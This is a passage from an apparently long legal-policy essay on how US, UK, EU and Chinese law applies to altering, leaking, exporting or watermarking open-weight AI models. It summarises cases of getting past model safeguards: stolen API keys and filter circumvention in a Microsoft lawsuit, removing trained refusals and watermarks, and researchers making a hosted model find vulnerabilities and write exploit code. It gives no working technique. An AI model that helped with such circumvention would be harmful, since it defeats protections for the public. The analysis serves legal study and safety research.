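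Microsoft replaced 379 compromised keys and reported abusive images and prompts to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. It also said it was preparing to refer the case to law enforcement in the United States and elsewhere. No final judgment or arrest appears to be public. Microsoft's *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008*, a list of its operations through June 2026, mentions only the seized domains in this case, although it reports arrests or prison sentences in some others. The lawsuit disrupted the group, but it is still unclear whether Microsoft's legal claims would survive a contested trial.

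The CFAA claim looks strong if Microsoft can prove the facts. Its service is closed to the general public, the defendants allegedly got in with stolen keys, and Microsoft says months of investigation cost it far more than $5,000. Three defendants don't appear to have made anything that broke Microsoft's terms, but Microsoft sued them anyway because the claim depends on how they got in, not what they made. The complaint doesn't include a claim for breach of contract.

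The DMCA claims are more doubtful. The Copyright Office accepts that a login system is a standard example of an access control, but it notes that most district courts don't regard using a valid password without permission as circumvention. In 2004, a New York court rejected a claim against a company that had entered a rival's system with a password issued to someone else. Microsoft alleges that the group also manipulated the requests it sent, which might persuade a court to treat this case differently. But Microsoft's further allegation, that the group circumvented its content filters, conflicts with the Copyright Office's view of such filters. Microsoft asked for $200 to $2,500 for each of at least 2,500 violations, which comes to between $500,000 and $6.25 million on each of its two DMCA claims.

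### The same claims against a self-run user

The table compares Microsoft's seven claims with the position of someone who downloads published weights and alters them at home.

| Claim | What Microsoft alleges | Altering published weights at home |
|---|---|---|
| CFAA | The group entered Microsoft's computers with stolen keys | The user has permission to use the computer |
| DMCA, circumvention | The group got past the key system and the content filters | The user didn't have to pass a lock to get the weights |
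| DMCA, tools | Members supplied tools for doing this | There is no access control for a tool to defeat |
| False designation of origin | Images carried hidden data naming Microsoft as their source | Possible only if the output misleadingly names a company |
| Racketeering | Members ran a continuing scheme of wire fraud and fraud with stolen credentials | Altering the model involves neither kind of fraud |
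| Trespass to chattels, or interference with another's property | The group burdened Microsoft's computers | The user doesn't touch the developer's computers |
| Interference with contract | The group spent credit that customers had paid for | The user doesn't spend any customer's credit |

The CFAA claim fails because the owner of a home computer doesn't need the developer's permission to use it, even though the machine may well be a "protected computer". The developer would also struggle to show the necessary loss, because nobody has entered or damaged its systems.

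Some scholars think a developer could still have a claim in certain cases. They argue that a user who removes a model's trained refusals to help with cyberattacks gains access to a part of the model that was off limits. Henderson and Lemley call this a stretch even for downloaded weights that the user retrains, because the developer has already handed over the entire model. They add that researchers can find and inspect the weights responsible for safe and unsafe behaviour. Their argument seems right, since the CFAA restricts access to computers, and it would be odd to treat a file as a separate computer with its own restricted areas.

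Section 1201 is a slightly closer call. The Copyright Office confined its analysis to hosted systems because it had no evidence that the law was obstructing research on self-run ones. It considered prompts that get past a filter without removing it, whereas someone running a model at home can delete the filter, which sounds more like "removing" or "deactivating" a technical measure. But the measure must also control access to a copyrighted work, and this user already has the whole file, which probably has no copyright. The Office did briefly discuss retraining a model and doubted that its earlier safety training was an effective control, partly because harmless retraining can weaken it by accident. NTIA's objection doesn't help the developer much either, because a self-run user normally writes the model's hidden instructions.

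Hacking and anti-circumvention laws can still apply in some related cases. Someone who broke the encryption on a model inside a phone app to extract it could face a section 1201 claim, at least if the encryption also protected copyrighted software, though such a model was never open-weight. Some developers require people to sign in and request approval before downloading weights. A person who used someone else's account to download them might have accessed the website without authorization, but that would not make later changes to the model hacking. The CFAA also still applies if a fraudster runs an open-weight model on a hijacked computer or a stolen cloud account.

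### Stolen and leaked weights

If an outsider breaks into a developer's servers and copies unpublished weights, the developer has a CFAA claim. It may also have a DMCA claim if the intruder broke encryption that protected a copyrighted work. An employee who was allowed to open the file and then leaked it is harder to sue for hacking, because under *Van Buren* using permitted access for a bad reason does not by itself violate the CFAA.

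Trade secret law is more useful against the employee. It protects valuable information that a company takes reasonable steps to keep secret, and Henderson and Lemley note that copyright law has not preempted it the way it preempts many other state claims. The developer could sue the person who stole or leaked the weights, and anyone who acquired them knowing they were stolen. Trade secret law permits reverse engineering, but that doesn't include copying a stolen file.

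A trade secret claim becomes weaker if the weights spread, as those of Meta's first LLaMA model did after they leaked. Once thousands of people have downloaded the weights, the developer will find it hard to argue that they are still secret, and a late downloader may not know where they came from. Downloading a file from a public website is not, by itself, hacking the developer. Even a successful claim would concern the taking or use of secret information, so it would be an awkward way to enforce a ban on fraud.

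### UK and EU law

British law appears to lead to the same result for different reasons. The Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it an offence to use a computer to access a program or data without authority, if the person knows they have none. A developer that publishes its weights has consented to people accessing them, although it might argue that it, rather than the laptop's owner, decides who may do so, since the Act refers to programs and data. The Act also covers unauthorised acts meant to impair a computer, a program or data. For these acts, authority comes from whoever is responsible for the computer, and at home that is normally the user. Stolen weights could be different, because the developer never consented to anyone having them.

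The EU's 2013 directive on attacks against information systems requires member states to criminalise intentionally accessing a system "without right" by breaching a security measure. The relevant permission is that of the system's owner or another rights holder, and someone who runs a model on their own computer normally owns the system. The directive's introductory text says that a breach of terms of service should not be the sole basis for criminal liability, which is close to the result in *Van Buren*. Member states can pass stricter laws, and no British or EU court seems to have applied these rules to someone altering a downloaded model.

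### Researchers who test models

Safety researchers often do some of the same things as people who misuse models, such as trying to get harmful output. If they test a hosted model, the company can close their accounts. The Copyright Office describes a study of jailbreak prompts that left Baidu's chatbot Ernie out of its main experiment, partly because Baidu suspended accounts after repeated attempts. The image service Midjourney banned a researcher who had reported that it reproduced copyrighted images. He opened two more accounts to finish the work, and Midjourney banned those too, without refunding his subscriptions.

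Researchers also worry about lawsuits. The Copyright Office refused to grant them the exemption they wanted from section 1201, although its reasoning should protect many of them from that section anyway. It found that the main obstacle was the hosts' control over their own services, which an exemption wouldn't change. It also worried that exempting this research would imply that similar work without an exemption was illegal. NTIA supported an exemption, relying on academics who said that fear of section 1201 was discouraging research, but the Copyright Office wanted specific examples of projects that researchers had abandoned for this reason. IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024) reports that an official stressed that the decision was not a judgment on the research itself.

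The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* notes that researchers can cite this reasoning if a company threatens them, but they still have no clear safe harbour (a rule that reliably protects good-faith work). Some techniques could expose them to claims under section 1201 or the CFAA. Since 2022, the Justice Department's policy has been not to prosecute good-faith security research under the CFAA, but companies can still sue, and research on bias may not count as security research.

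Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed in 2024 that AI companies make two commitments to researchers. The first is a legal safe harbour, a promise not to sue those who act in good faith and follow the company's rules for reporting problems. The second is a technical safe harbour, which protects their accounts from suspension. Researchers need both, because someone who can't be sued can still lose access halfway through an experiment. A company could reasonably object that malicious users will also claim to be doing research. Longpre and colleagues suggest that independent bodies, such as universities, could vet researchers, though this might leave out people who don't work for a recognised institution.

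Researchers who download weights mostly avoid these problems. The U.S. Copyright Office quotes Longpre and colleagues' observation that independent testing has concentrated on Meta's models because researchers can run them locally without risking their accounts. A licence may still forbid them to remove safeguards, but the developer would have to rely on a doubtful contract claim. Hosted products also usually include filters and hidden instructions that aren't in the weights, so a researcher who wants to test those still needs an account.

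## What happens to statutes that work through licence terms?

A statute that works through licence terms can be effective when the developer knows who its licensees are, but it does little about a stranger who has downloaded the weights. California's AI Transparency Act took this approach, requiring developers to put a particular clause in their licences and to cut off licensees who broke it. That rule was in force for less than two months in 2026 before the legislature replaced it with a system of notices and reports. The European Union's AI Act uses developers' terms differently, letting a developer's own description of its system help determine which legal duties apply and who has them.

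### California's original rule

The *AI Transparency Act* (2024) in the California Business and Professions Code is meant to help people recognise AI-made images, video and audio. Developers must include hidden data, called a latent disclosure, in this material. The data must name the developer and the system, and give the time of creation and a unique identifier. Developers can attach it to the file or embed it in the picture or sound as an invisible watermark.

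The Act doesn't require marks on text, so it wouldn't cover the fraudulent invoice emails, but it would matter if the fraudster also cloned the finance director's voice. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *California AI Transparency Act* (2026), an analysis written for legislators, describes a similar fraud in Hong Kong, where a company lost $25.6 million after a fake chief financial officer ordered transfers on a video call.

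The original Act applied to "covered providers", meaning anyone who produced a generative AI system that was publicly accessible in California and had more than one million monthly visitors or users. A covered provider that licensed its system to someone else had to "require by contract that the licensee maintain the system's capability" to include the hidden data. If the provider knew that a licensee had disabled this capability, it had to "revoke the license within 96 hours of discovering the licensee's action", and the licensee then had to stop using the system.

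A provider that broke these rules faced a civil penalty of $5,000 per violation. Each day counted as a separate violation, so a provider that revoked a licence a month late could owe about $150,000. If a licensee kept using the model after losing its licence, the Attorney General or a local government's lawyers could ask for a court order and their legal costs, but not a penalty.

This public backing would have solved some of the problems a developer faces when it sues over its own licence, because the state's lawyers wouldn't have had to prove that anyone owned a copyright in the weights or had lost money. But the duty to stop still depended on a licence. A licensee could have argued that nobody owns the weights, so it had never needed permission to use them and revoking that permission changed nothing. A court might well have rejected this argument, since a legislature can order people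 to stop using a product whether or not anyone owns it.

No court is likely to settle the point now. The Act was due to start on 1 January 2026, but a 2025 law, AB 853, postponed it to 2 August. SB 1000 then rewrote the licensing rules with immediate effect on 30 September. It also ended any pending lawsuit over conduct that the new version allows.

### The 2026 rewrite

The table compares the original licensing rules with those in SB 1000, whose text CalMatters (2026) publishes.

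| | From 2 August 2026 | Since 30 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | Those with more than one million monthly visitors or users | Any developer of a system publicly accessible in California |
| When granting a licence | Require the licensee by contract to keep the marking capability | Notify the licensee of its obligations under the Act |
| On learning that a licensee has disabled the marks | Revoke the licence within 96 hours | If the licensee is identifiable, terminate its authorisation or send it a notice within 72 hours |
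| What the licensee must do | Stop using the system once the licence is revoked | After a notice, restore compliance or stop using and sharing the system, and report back within 96 hours |
| If the licensee doesn't comply | Public lawyers can seek a court order and costs | The developer reports it to the Attorney General, and penalties of $5,000 per violation apply |

The change in coverage especially matters for open-weight models. The Build, a software blog, estimated that the old threshold reached perhaps a dozen companies. The threshold was also hard to apply to a model that people run at home, because nobody can count the users, and a single download may go unused or be copied for a whole office. With the threshold gone, a hobbyist who publishes a modified image model may also be a covered provider.

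The licensing rules changed partly because of a dispute over whether a developer can revoke an open-source licence. GitHub joined Hugging Face, Mozilla and the image-model company Black Forest Labs in opposing the revocation rule. They argued that open-source licences are perpetual and irrevocable so that people can build on each other's work without worrying about losing permission. They also thought revocation was unnecessary, because the Act already applied directly to developers who modify and deploy AI systems. This second argument was weak while the Act had a threshold of a million users, since few people who modify a model have that many, but it is stronger now that the threshold is gone.

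Bradley Kühn of the Software Freedom Conservancy, a free software charity, thought the companies were misleading legislators. In *GitHub & other LLM-gen-AI Companies Urge You to Misdirect California Legislature*, Kühn (2026) pointed out that most widely used AI systems are not open source and that permissive licences let a distributor impose extra terms. The GPL, the best-known copyleft licence, already terminates when someone breaks it, and it forbids people from passing on the software if another legal obligation prevents them from complying with the licence.

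Kühn is right that a company could write a revocable licence for its next model, but that doesn't help with models already released under an irrevocable one. Black Forest Labs, for example, released its image model FLUX.1 schnell under Apache 2.0. The developer can't withdraw that licence from people who downloaded the model over a missing watermark, even if, as Kühn might reply, a model published without its training data isn't truly open source.

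WITNESS (2026), an organisation that helps people document events on video, sided with Kühn and asked legislators to keep mandatory termination. It called this "the only tool available" against a licensee who removes the marks and carries on. It also worried that if some AI content is marked and some isn't, people will learn that the marks are unreliable. The legislature made termination optional.

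The notice is probably a better tool than terminating the licence, because a statute requires any licensee who receives one to comply, even if the licence is irrevocable or the weights have no copyright. SB 1000 removed the requirement that a licensee stop using the system after its licence ended, so a developer that terminates without sending a notice can apparently rely only on ordinary licence law. Relying on the notice moves the Act closer to the direct regulation that Henderson and Lemley prefer. It also partly answers a complaint from the trade group TechNet, reported by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, that the bill made developers police their customers.

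### A known customer and an unknown downloader

Suppose an advertising agency pays to use a developer's hosted voice model. The developer's servers mark each recording with hidden data before it reaches the agency, so the agency cannot disable the marking inside the model. The licensing rules hardly matter here because the developer does the marking itself.

They matter more if the agency has signed a licence to run the weights on its own servers, where it can switch the marking off. The developer might learn that the marking is off from an employee, or from an unmarked recording in one of the agency's advertisements. It then knows where to send the notice. If the agency doesn't reply, the developer gives the agency's name to the Attorney General, who can sue it because it is a business with an address and a bank account.

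Now suppose the fraudster downloads an open-weight voice model without giving a name, disables the marking and uploads the altered version under a pseudonym, and a student downloads that version. The developer can put the initial notice in its licence or beside the official download, so the fraudster may well have seen it. The student probably hasn't, because people rarely include the licence documents when they pass models on.

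The developer also has to act only if it knows about the change, and SB 1000 expressly exempts it from any duty to monitor or investigate. It might notice the altered version on a public website, but it can't see what the fraudster or the student does at home. Even if it knows about a change, the licensee must be "identifiable", a word the Act doesn't define. A username might be enough if the developer can send a message to the account. If the fraudster ignores the message, the developer can report the username, but the Attorney General would need the website's records to find the person. Terminating the licence would achieve even less, because the file would keep working on both computers.

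The Build goes further and argues that a developer using a permissive licence has no licensees in the relevant sense. That seems doubtful, because a licence offered to everyone is still a licence. If a well-known company altered an Apache-licensed model and published it under its own name, the developer would have an identifiable licensee and would have to send the notice.

The Act also bars developers from demanding personal information as a condition of access beyond what is "strictly necessary" to comply with the Act. This protects users' privacy but makes it harder for developers to learn who their licensees are. A developer with no duty to monitor its licensees would struggle to show that it needs every downloader's name, so collecting names to enforce its licence could break the rule.

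SB 1000 gives the state a way to reach the fraudster without relying on the licence. By publishing the altered model, the fraudster has arguably produced a publicly accessible AI system and become a covered provider, with a direct duty to mark the model's output. The state would still have to find the fraudster. The student keeps the model at home and hasn't made it available to anyone, so the student has no duty under this Act to restore the marks unless a notice arrives, which probably won't happen.

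Most people who want an unmarked picture can get one without altering a model. Screenshots, file compression and ordinary editing software can remove watermarks, according to the committee's analysis. WITNESS adds that cropping or converting a file breaks Content Credentials, the most widely used system for recording where media came from, because the record is tied to the file's exact contents. An early version of AB 853 would have banned tools made mainly for removing the hidden data, but the legislature dropped that ban, and the Act doesn't forbid ordinary users from removing a mark.

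### Marking the output of weights that anyone can change

The hidden data must also be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove or tamper with". A hosting company can at least stop its customers from interfering with the software that adds this data, but a developer that publishes its model's weights can't, because users can delete the marking step or retrain the model until a built-in watermark disappears. According to The Build, this could take an afternoon.

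The requirement applies only "to the extent it is technically feasible", and The Build describes two possible readings. Either the exception excuses open-weight developers from marking altogether, or publishing open-weight image models in California is unlawful. A court may prefer a more moderate reading. A developer can feasibly release a model with marking switched on and make the mark as hard to remove as current methods allow. The Act could require that much without making the developer responsible for what others later do to the model. The developer's duty also covers only content from its own system, and it is debatable whether a heavily altered model on someone else's computer is still the developer's system.

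Small developers have a similar difficulty with the free tool the Act requires them to offer for checking whether a file came from a particular system. SB 1000 allows them to direct users to another organisation's tool, which saves them the cost of running their own. But that tool must be easy to reach through the system's user interface, and a file of weights doesn't have an interface.

### Websites that offer weights for download

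AB 853, the legislature's second attempt, regulates the websites that distribute models and doesn't depend on a licence. From 1 January 2027, a site that offers the source code or weights of a generative AI system for download "shall not knowingly make available a GenAI system that does not place disclosures" under the Act. SB 1000 did not change this rule. The state can enforce it without identifying downloaders or showing that anyone agreed to any terms. The rule has no minimum site size, so it covers a university's server or a hobbyist's project page as well as Hugging Face.

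The rule depends heavily on the word "knowingly". CalMatters' *AB 853* (2025), which collects the bill's successive versions, shows that an earlier draft didn't include the word. Under that draft, a model hub could have been liable for any unmarked model it hosted, even if nobody had complained about it. Hugging Face hosts well over a million models, so it couldn't realistically have tested them all.

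The Act doesn't define "knowingly". California's Penal Code uses the word to mean knowing the relevant facts, whether or not the person knows they are breaking the law. The Penal Code doesn't govern this Act, but a court might borrow the definition. A hub would then be at risk if its staff had tested a model and found no marks in its output, or had read a description saying that someone had removed the watermark. A detailed complaint would probably be enough too. It is much less clear that a hub "knows" about a particular model just because it is aware that many image models don't mark their output.

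A hub could respond by not testing the models it hosts. SB 1000's sentence about not having to monitor covers only developers and their licensees, but a hub that never tests anything will seldom know that a model breaks the rule. The Build expects lawyers to be more cautious, and predicts that hubs will use automatic filters, block Californian visitors or require uploaders to certify their models. Certification would take little work for the hub, but a fraudster could easily lie.

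Even an honest hub may find it hard to tell whether a model complies. The weights often produce an unmarked image, and separate software adds the mark. The same file can therefore produce marked images in one program and unmarked images in another, and the Act doesn't specify which program the hub should assume people will use.

The Act requires marks only on images, video and audio, so a hub can probably go on offering text-only models. It also exempts some video games and, until 2029, systems designed mainly as assistive technology, such as synthetic voices for people who can't speak. Falsely claiming the assistive technology exemption carries a penalty of $50,000 a day. The Act doesn't expressly exempt older models, and people still download image models released years before it existed. If a hub knows that one of these models doesn't mark its output, it may have to stop offering the model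 to Californians, even if the developer has gone out of business.

A mirror (a site that offers a copy of the same files) is itself a hosting platform, but the state would have to show that its operator also knew about the missing marks, and a warning sent to Hugging Face doesn't prove that. An operator abroad may ignore California law.

The penalty of $5,000 per violation may be too small to deter a large hub. The provision that makes each day a separate violation lists developers, large online platforms and makers of cameras and recorders, but not hubs. A court would have to decide whether offering one unmarked model for a year is a single violation or a new one with every download.

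Also from January 2027, social networks and other platforms with more than two million monthly users must check posts for standardised hidden data and show users what they find. If the fraudster's altered model never added such data, the platforms will have none to show. No court seems to have interpreted any of these rules yet.

### Intended purpose under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's credit. A system's classification often depends on its intended purpose, which the Act defines as "the use for which an AI system is intended by the provider". The provider is usually the developer, and evidence of its intent includes its instructions, advertising and technical documentation. A developer can therefore keep a general chatbot out of the high-risk group by presenting it as one and excluding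 uses such as recruitment. The exclusion has to be believable, so a line in the small print won't help much if the company's advertisements show managers using the product to choose staff.

Article 25 covers cases where someone ignores the exclusion. Suppose a recruitment agency takes a general-purpose system whose terms forbid employment decisions, runs it on its own computers and uses it to rank applicants. The agency has changed the system's purpose and become the provider of a high-risk system. Once the high-risk rules apply, it will need to manage risks, keep technical documentation, arrange human oversight and have the system assessed. The original developer stops being the provider of that particular system. It would normally still have to give the agency information and technical access, but it need not hand over documentation if it had clearly specified that nobody should turn its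 system into a high-risk one.

None of this requires an enforceable licence. The exclusion determines how the law divides responsibility between the developer and the agency, so it is much more useful here than in a lawsuit. But it mostly protects the developer. It doesn't stop the agency from ranking applicants, and a regulator will probably learn about the agency's system only if an applicant complains or the agency reports itself.

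Article 25 is also hard to apply to some open-weight releases, because it covers AI systems, and weights alone are usually a model rather than a complete system. If the agency downloads only the weights and builds its own recruitment tool around them, it is probably the provider from the start, whatever the licence allows.

### Open-source exemptions in the EU

The AI Act also places fewer obligations on developers who release their work under certain licences. It largely exempts systems released under free and open-source licences, but not if they are high-risk, use a prohibited practice or fall under the Act's transparency rules. A separate exemption covers general-purpose models, such as large language models, if the licence lets people access, use, modify and distribute the model and the developer publishes the weights and information about the model's architecture and use. These developers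 don't have to prepare certain technical documents for regulators or for companies that build on the model, but they still need a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. The exemption doesn't cover the most capable models, which the Act classes as posing systemic risk.

The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models interpret "free and open-source" fairly strictly. A licence doesn't qualify if it permits only research or non-commercial use, bans redistribution, or requires a separate licence once a product reaches a certain number of users, as Llama's does at 700 million. It is harder to say whether a narrow ban on dangerous uses disqualifies a licence, because its purpose is safety rather than control of the market.

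EU law thus gives a developer some reason to put its exclusions in the documentation, where they still count towards intended purpose, rather than in the licence, where they could disqualify the developer from the exemption. Doing so would repeat the problem with Alibaba's Qwen models, which have a usage policy separate from a licence that permits everything.

The open-source exemption doesn't cover the EU's own marking rule. Providers of systems that generate audio, images, video or text must make the output detectable as artificial, as far as technically feasible. In the California State Senate's *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1* (2026), the chairs of an EU working group call the European rules "aligned" with California's and say they start on 2 August 2026. Unlike California's law, however, the EU rule covers text and doesn't require developers to revoke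 licences. According to GitHub, the EU's code of practice on transparency allows open-source developers to meet their responsibility to later users by describing good practice in the documentation. That is realistic for someone who gives a model away, but it works only if the documentation stays with the model.

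## What happens to rules that depend on knowing who the user is?

On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered the AI company Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The order covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. According to *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026), the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

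A rule about who may use a model depends on a company that can check its users or, if it can't, block them all. Nobody can do either for a self-run model. Export controls, China's real-name rules and age checks for chatbots all have this weakness, although some of them still apply to companies that host models or rent out servers.

### The Fable and Mythos directive

Anthropic had released Fable and Mythos, two versions of the same underlying model, on 9 June. Fable had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos had fewer and went to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity. Researchers at Amazon then found a way to make Fable identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. In one case, Fable also wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. The government learned of the researchers' report, and its order reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm on a Friday.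 Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), by the law firm Spencer Fane.

The two sides disagreed about how serious the problem was. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) quotes David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, as saying that the technique enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the vulnerabilities were minor and already known. It later found that several less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, including Kimi K2.7, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Moonshot.

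Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, which concerns one narrow finding and not everything Fable can do. But if the result is right, the order kept foreigners away from something they could get elsewhere. Four members of Congress asked the Commerce Department in a letter whether other public models, including open-weight ones, had the same capability and remained unrestricted (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026).

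On 26 June the department let a list of organisations use Mythos again. Tech Policy Press reports that the permission covered their foreign employees and Anthropic's. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The department withdrew the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned to users worldwide the next day.

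A list of approved organisations is easier to administer than a nationality rule, because the company only has to check whether its customer is on the list. The government has used such a list elsewhere. OpenAI first launched its GPT-5.6 Sol model to about 20 organisations approved by the White House, according to the law firm Steptoe. By October the administration had a broader framework for access to advanced models but hadn't published it. Conner (2026) notes in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI* that outsiders couldn't tell which models it covered.

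### Is using a hosted model an export?

The government relied on the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), the Commerce Department's rules on sending goods, software and technology abroad. It sent an "is informed" letter, a private notice that a company needs a licence for a particular kind of export. The department has often sent such letters about chip sales to China, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* calls the breadth of this one unprecedented.

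The letter cited a power to set interim controls on emerging technology and a rule about military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Lutnick wrote that officials feared these users could deploy the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). But the order barred nearly everyone who wasn't a US citizen or lawful permanent resident, including people with no ties to military intelligence, such as a Canadian accountant.

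It is also doubtful whether answering a foreigner's prompt counts as an export. Under the EAR, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country (a "deemed export"). Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that answering a prompt doesn't release the model, because the user never receives its weights or source code. The department said in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside the EAR. Rozenshtein adds that in January the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to extend export controls to foreigners' remote use of controlled technology, which would hardly have been necessary if the law already covered such use.

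The government's reading has some support. Loveless, in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, points out that export controls have always covered intangible technology, and that an advanced AI model is the kind of civilian and military technology they exist to govern. The department could also point to distillation, in which someone sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains another model on the answers. Harvard Law Review replies that the deemed-export rule excludes object code, even though a skilled engineer can, with much work, reconstruct the source code from it. That answer seems good for ordinary users but weaker for a rival laboratory that sends millions of prompts.

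The department might have a stronger case for regulating individual answers, because an answer that contains information needed to build a controlled item may itself be controlled technology. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* describes tests by the Law Reform Institute on models from four leading US developers. Without trick prompts, every model produced information that would probably count as controlled military data in at least one category. The article concludes that the host is the exporter because it decides who gets access, and that the host may be liable even if a user deceives the model. This theory supports blocking dangerous answers more readily than banning a whole model.

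A self-run model has no host for the theory to apply to. If someone in Beijing gets missile calculations from a model on their own laptop, no American company sends them anything at that moment. An American who emails the same calculations to Beijing may well be exporting them, but the government would have to find and prosecute that person.

The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) says it is novel to claim either that a model is itself a controlled item or that giving access to it is an export. The company Legion Legaltech sued over the directive on 23 June, but no court seems to have decided either claim.

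### Published weights

Weights fit export law much better than prompts do. Rozenshtein's analysis suggests that if Anthropic sent Fable's secret weights to a laboratory abroad, the department could treat the file itself as the controlled technology. But the EAR don't apply to "published" technology and software, meaning material available to the public without restrictions on passing it on. The exclusion exists partly because controlling something anyone can already get would be futile.

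A model that anyone can download from Hugging Face under Apache 2.0 easily fits this definition. It is less clear whether a model fits if the developer approves each downloader or forbids people to share the file, since both restrict passing it on. A licence term against fraud restricts only what people do with the model, so it probably doesn't affect the exclusion.

The Biden administration's January 2025 rule on AI diffusion added model weights to the list of controlled items for the first time. It covered only closed models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg notes that it also left out closed models less powerful than the best open-weight model. Each better open-weight release would have freed more closed models from control. The Commerce Department reasoned that nobody would bother to steal a model weaker than one they could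 download, and that the benefits of publishing weights outweighed the risks at the time. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, two days before companies had to start complying with most of it.

Just Security's *Export Controls on Open-Source Models Will Not Win the AI Race* argues that a rule covering open weights would require developers to check the identity of every downloader, which would end open access. It also argues that foreign buyers could still get the weights through an intermediary.

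If Anthropic had published Fable's weights on 9 June instead of hosting the model, people in many countries would have had copies by the evening of 12 June. Lutnick could have ordered Anthropic to close its download page, and perhaps written to American hubs and hosts. But none of them could have disabled a copy on someone's computer, so nobody could have carried out the order to suspend access. The compromise that ended the dispute wouldn't have worked either, because Anthropic couldn't have made those users install its new filter.

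### Where export controls can still work

In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) accepts that developers lose control once they publish weights. He argues that export controls can still reduce the risks, but only "at the right chokepoints".

Hardware is a plausible candidate, because a chip can't be copied like a file. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, reports on a November 2026 rule that restricts sales of US AI chips to third-party data centres in countries under an arms embargo, and requires licences for five more countries. This could make it harder to run the largest open-weight models there. The rule does little to stop the invoice fraudster, who needs only a small model that runs on a home computer.

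The government could also act against the companies that distribute or run a model. An article in Tech Policy Press argues that a US ban on a dangerous open-weight model could reach Hugging Face and the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The model would survive underground, but ordinary businesses would avoid it. The article concedes that US law cannot easily reach companies and data centres abroad. Its argument is strongest for models that need rented servers, because people need the server each time they use the model, whereas they can download a small model once and run it on their own computers. Whether the government may ban the publication of weights at all is partly a free speech question, discussed later with developer liability.

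### China's rules for public AI services

China explicitly requires hosting companies to know and police their users. Its Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, require a provider to sign a service agreement with each registered user. If the provider finds someone using the service to break the law, it must act against them, for example by warning them, limiting functions or ending the service. It must also keep records and report the matter to the authorities.

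The real-name requirement comes mainly from a separate regulation on "deep synthesis", China's term for technology that generates or alters text, images, sound and video. Providers must verify their users' identities, for instance by mobile or identity card number. The first draft of the Interim Measures had its own real-name clause, but the final version requires the service agreement instead. The change probably makes little difference to most chatbots, which the deep synthesis rules already cover.

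These rules would make the invoice fraudster much easier to trace. Chinese phone companies register numbers to identified people, so an account linked to a phone number can normally be traced to a real person, even if that person lent or sold the number, whereas an American account may lead only to an invented name and a prepaid card.

But the Interim Measures apply only to those who offer generative AI services to the public in mainland China. They expressly exclude companies, universities and research institutes that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public. A person who runs DeepSeek's R1 at home isn't providing a service, so there is no agreement to sign and no provider to check the user's identity or report a crime. If they put the model on a public website, they become a provider with those duties. A company that sells access to R1 through a programming interface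 is also covered, even though it didn't develop the model.

The Measures don't clearly settle whether DeepSeek provides a service merely by publishing weights. The government may eventually limit such releases, but Webster (2026) thinks it hasn't decided how to balance openness against control (*Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*). In a July 2026 speech, President Xi Jinping called for both more open source and "security and controllability". Commentators at Lawfare suspect that Beijing won't tolerate powerful models for long if anyone can remove their safeguards.

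### Age checks for chatbots

Age rules need less information than nationality rules, because the company only has to know whether a user is old enough. The strictest apply to sexual material. Since January 2025, the UK's Online Safety Act has required online services that publish pornography, including pictures made by their own AI tools, to use "highly effective" age checks. This duty doesn't cover purely written material. Matching a face to photo identification can qualify as a check, but ticking a box that says "I am over 18" can't. Australia brought AI companion chatbots under similar rules in March 2026.

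California's law on companion chatbots, SB 243, took effect in January 2026 and is less demanding. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must remind them at least every three hours that they are talking to a machine and should take a break. It must also take reasonable steps to prevent sexually explicit images. The law doesn't require operators to find out users' ages, so an operator that never asks may have fewer duties.

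The GUARD Act, a bill introduced in the US Senate in October 2025, would go further and require chatbot users to hold accounts and prove their age. Congress doesn't appear to have passed it. As introduced, it applies to anyone who "otherwise makes available" a chatbot, including as a software application. That wording might cover the maker of a program for running models at home, but it would be harder to apply to someone who publishes only weights.

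None of the rules now in force requires an age check when a teenager runs a model on a home computer. An image model on a laptop isn't an online service, and the teenager is both its operator and its only user. A website that lets the public use the same model has to comply, whoever developed it.

California's Digital Age Assurance Act comes closest to regulating the home computer. As passed in 2025, it requires operating systems to ask for the user's age when someone sets up an account, and to send an age bracket to apps that request it. It is due to take effect in January 2027. A program for running local models could receive the age bracket, and its developer would then be treated as knowing the user's age. But the Act doesn't require proof of age, and a file of weights can't request the age bracket. A teenager could also choose a program whose developer ignores the law.

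### Customer identification for cloud computing

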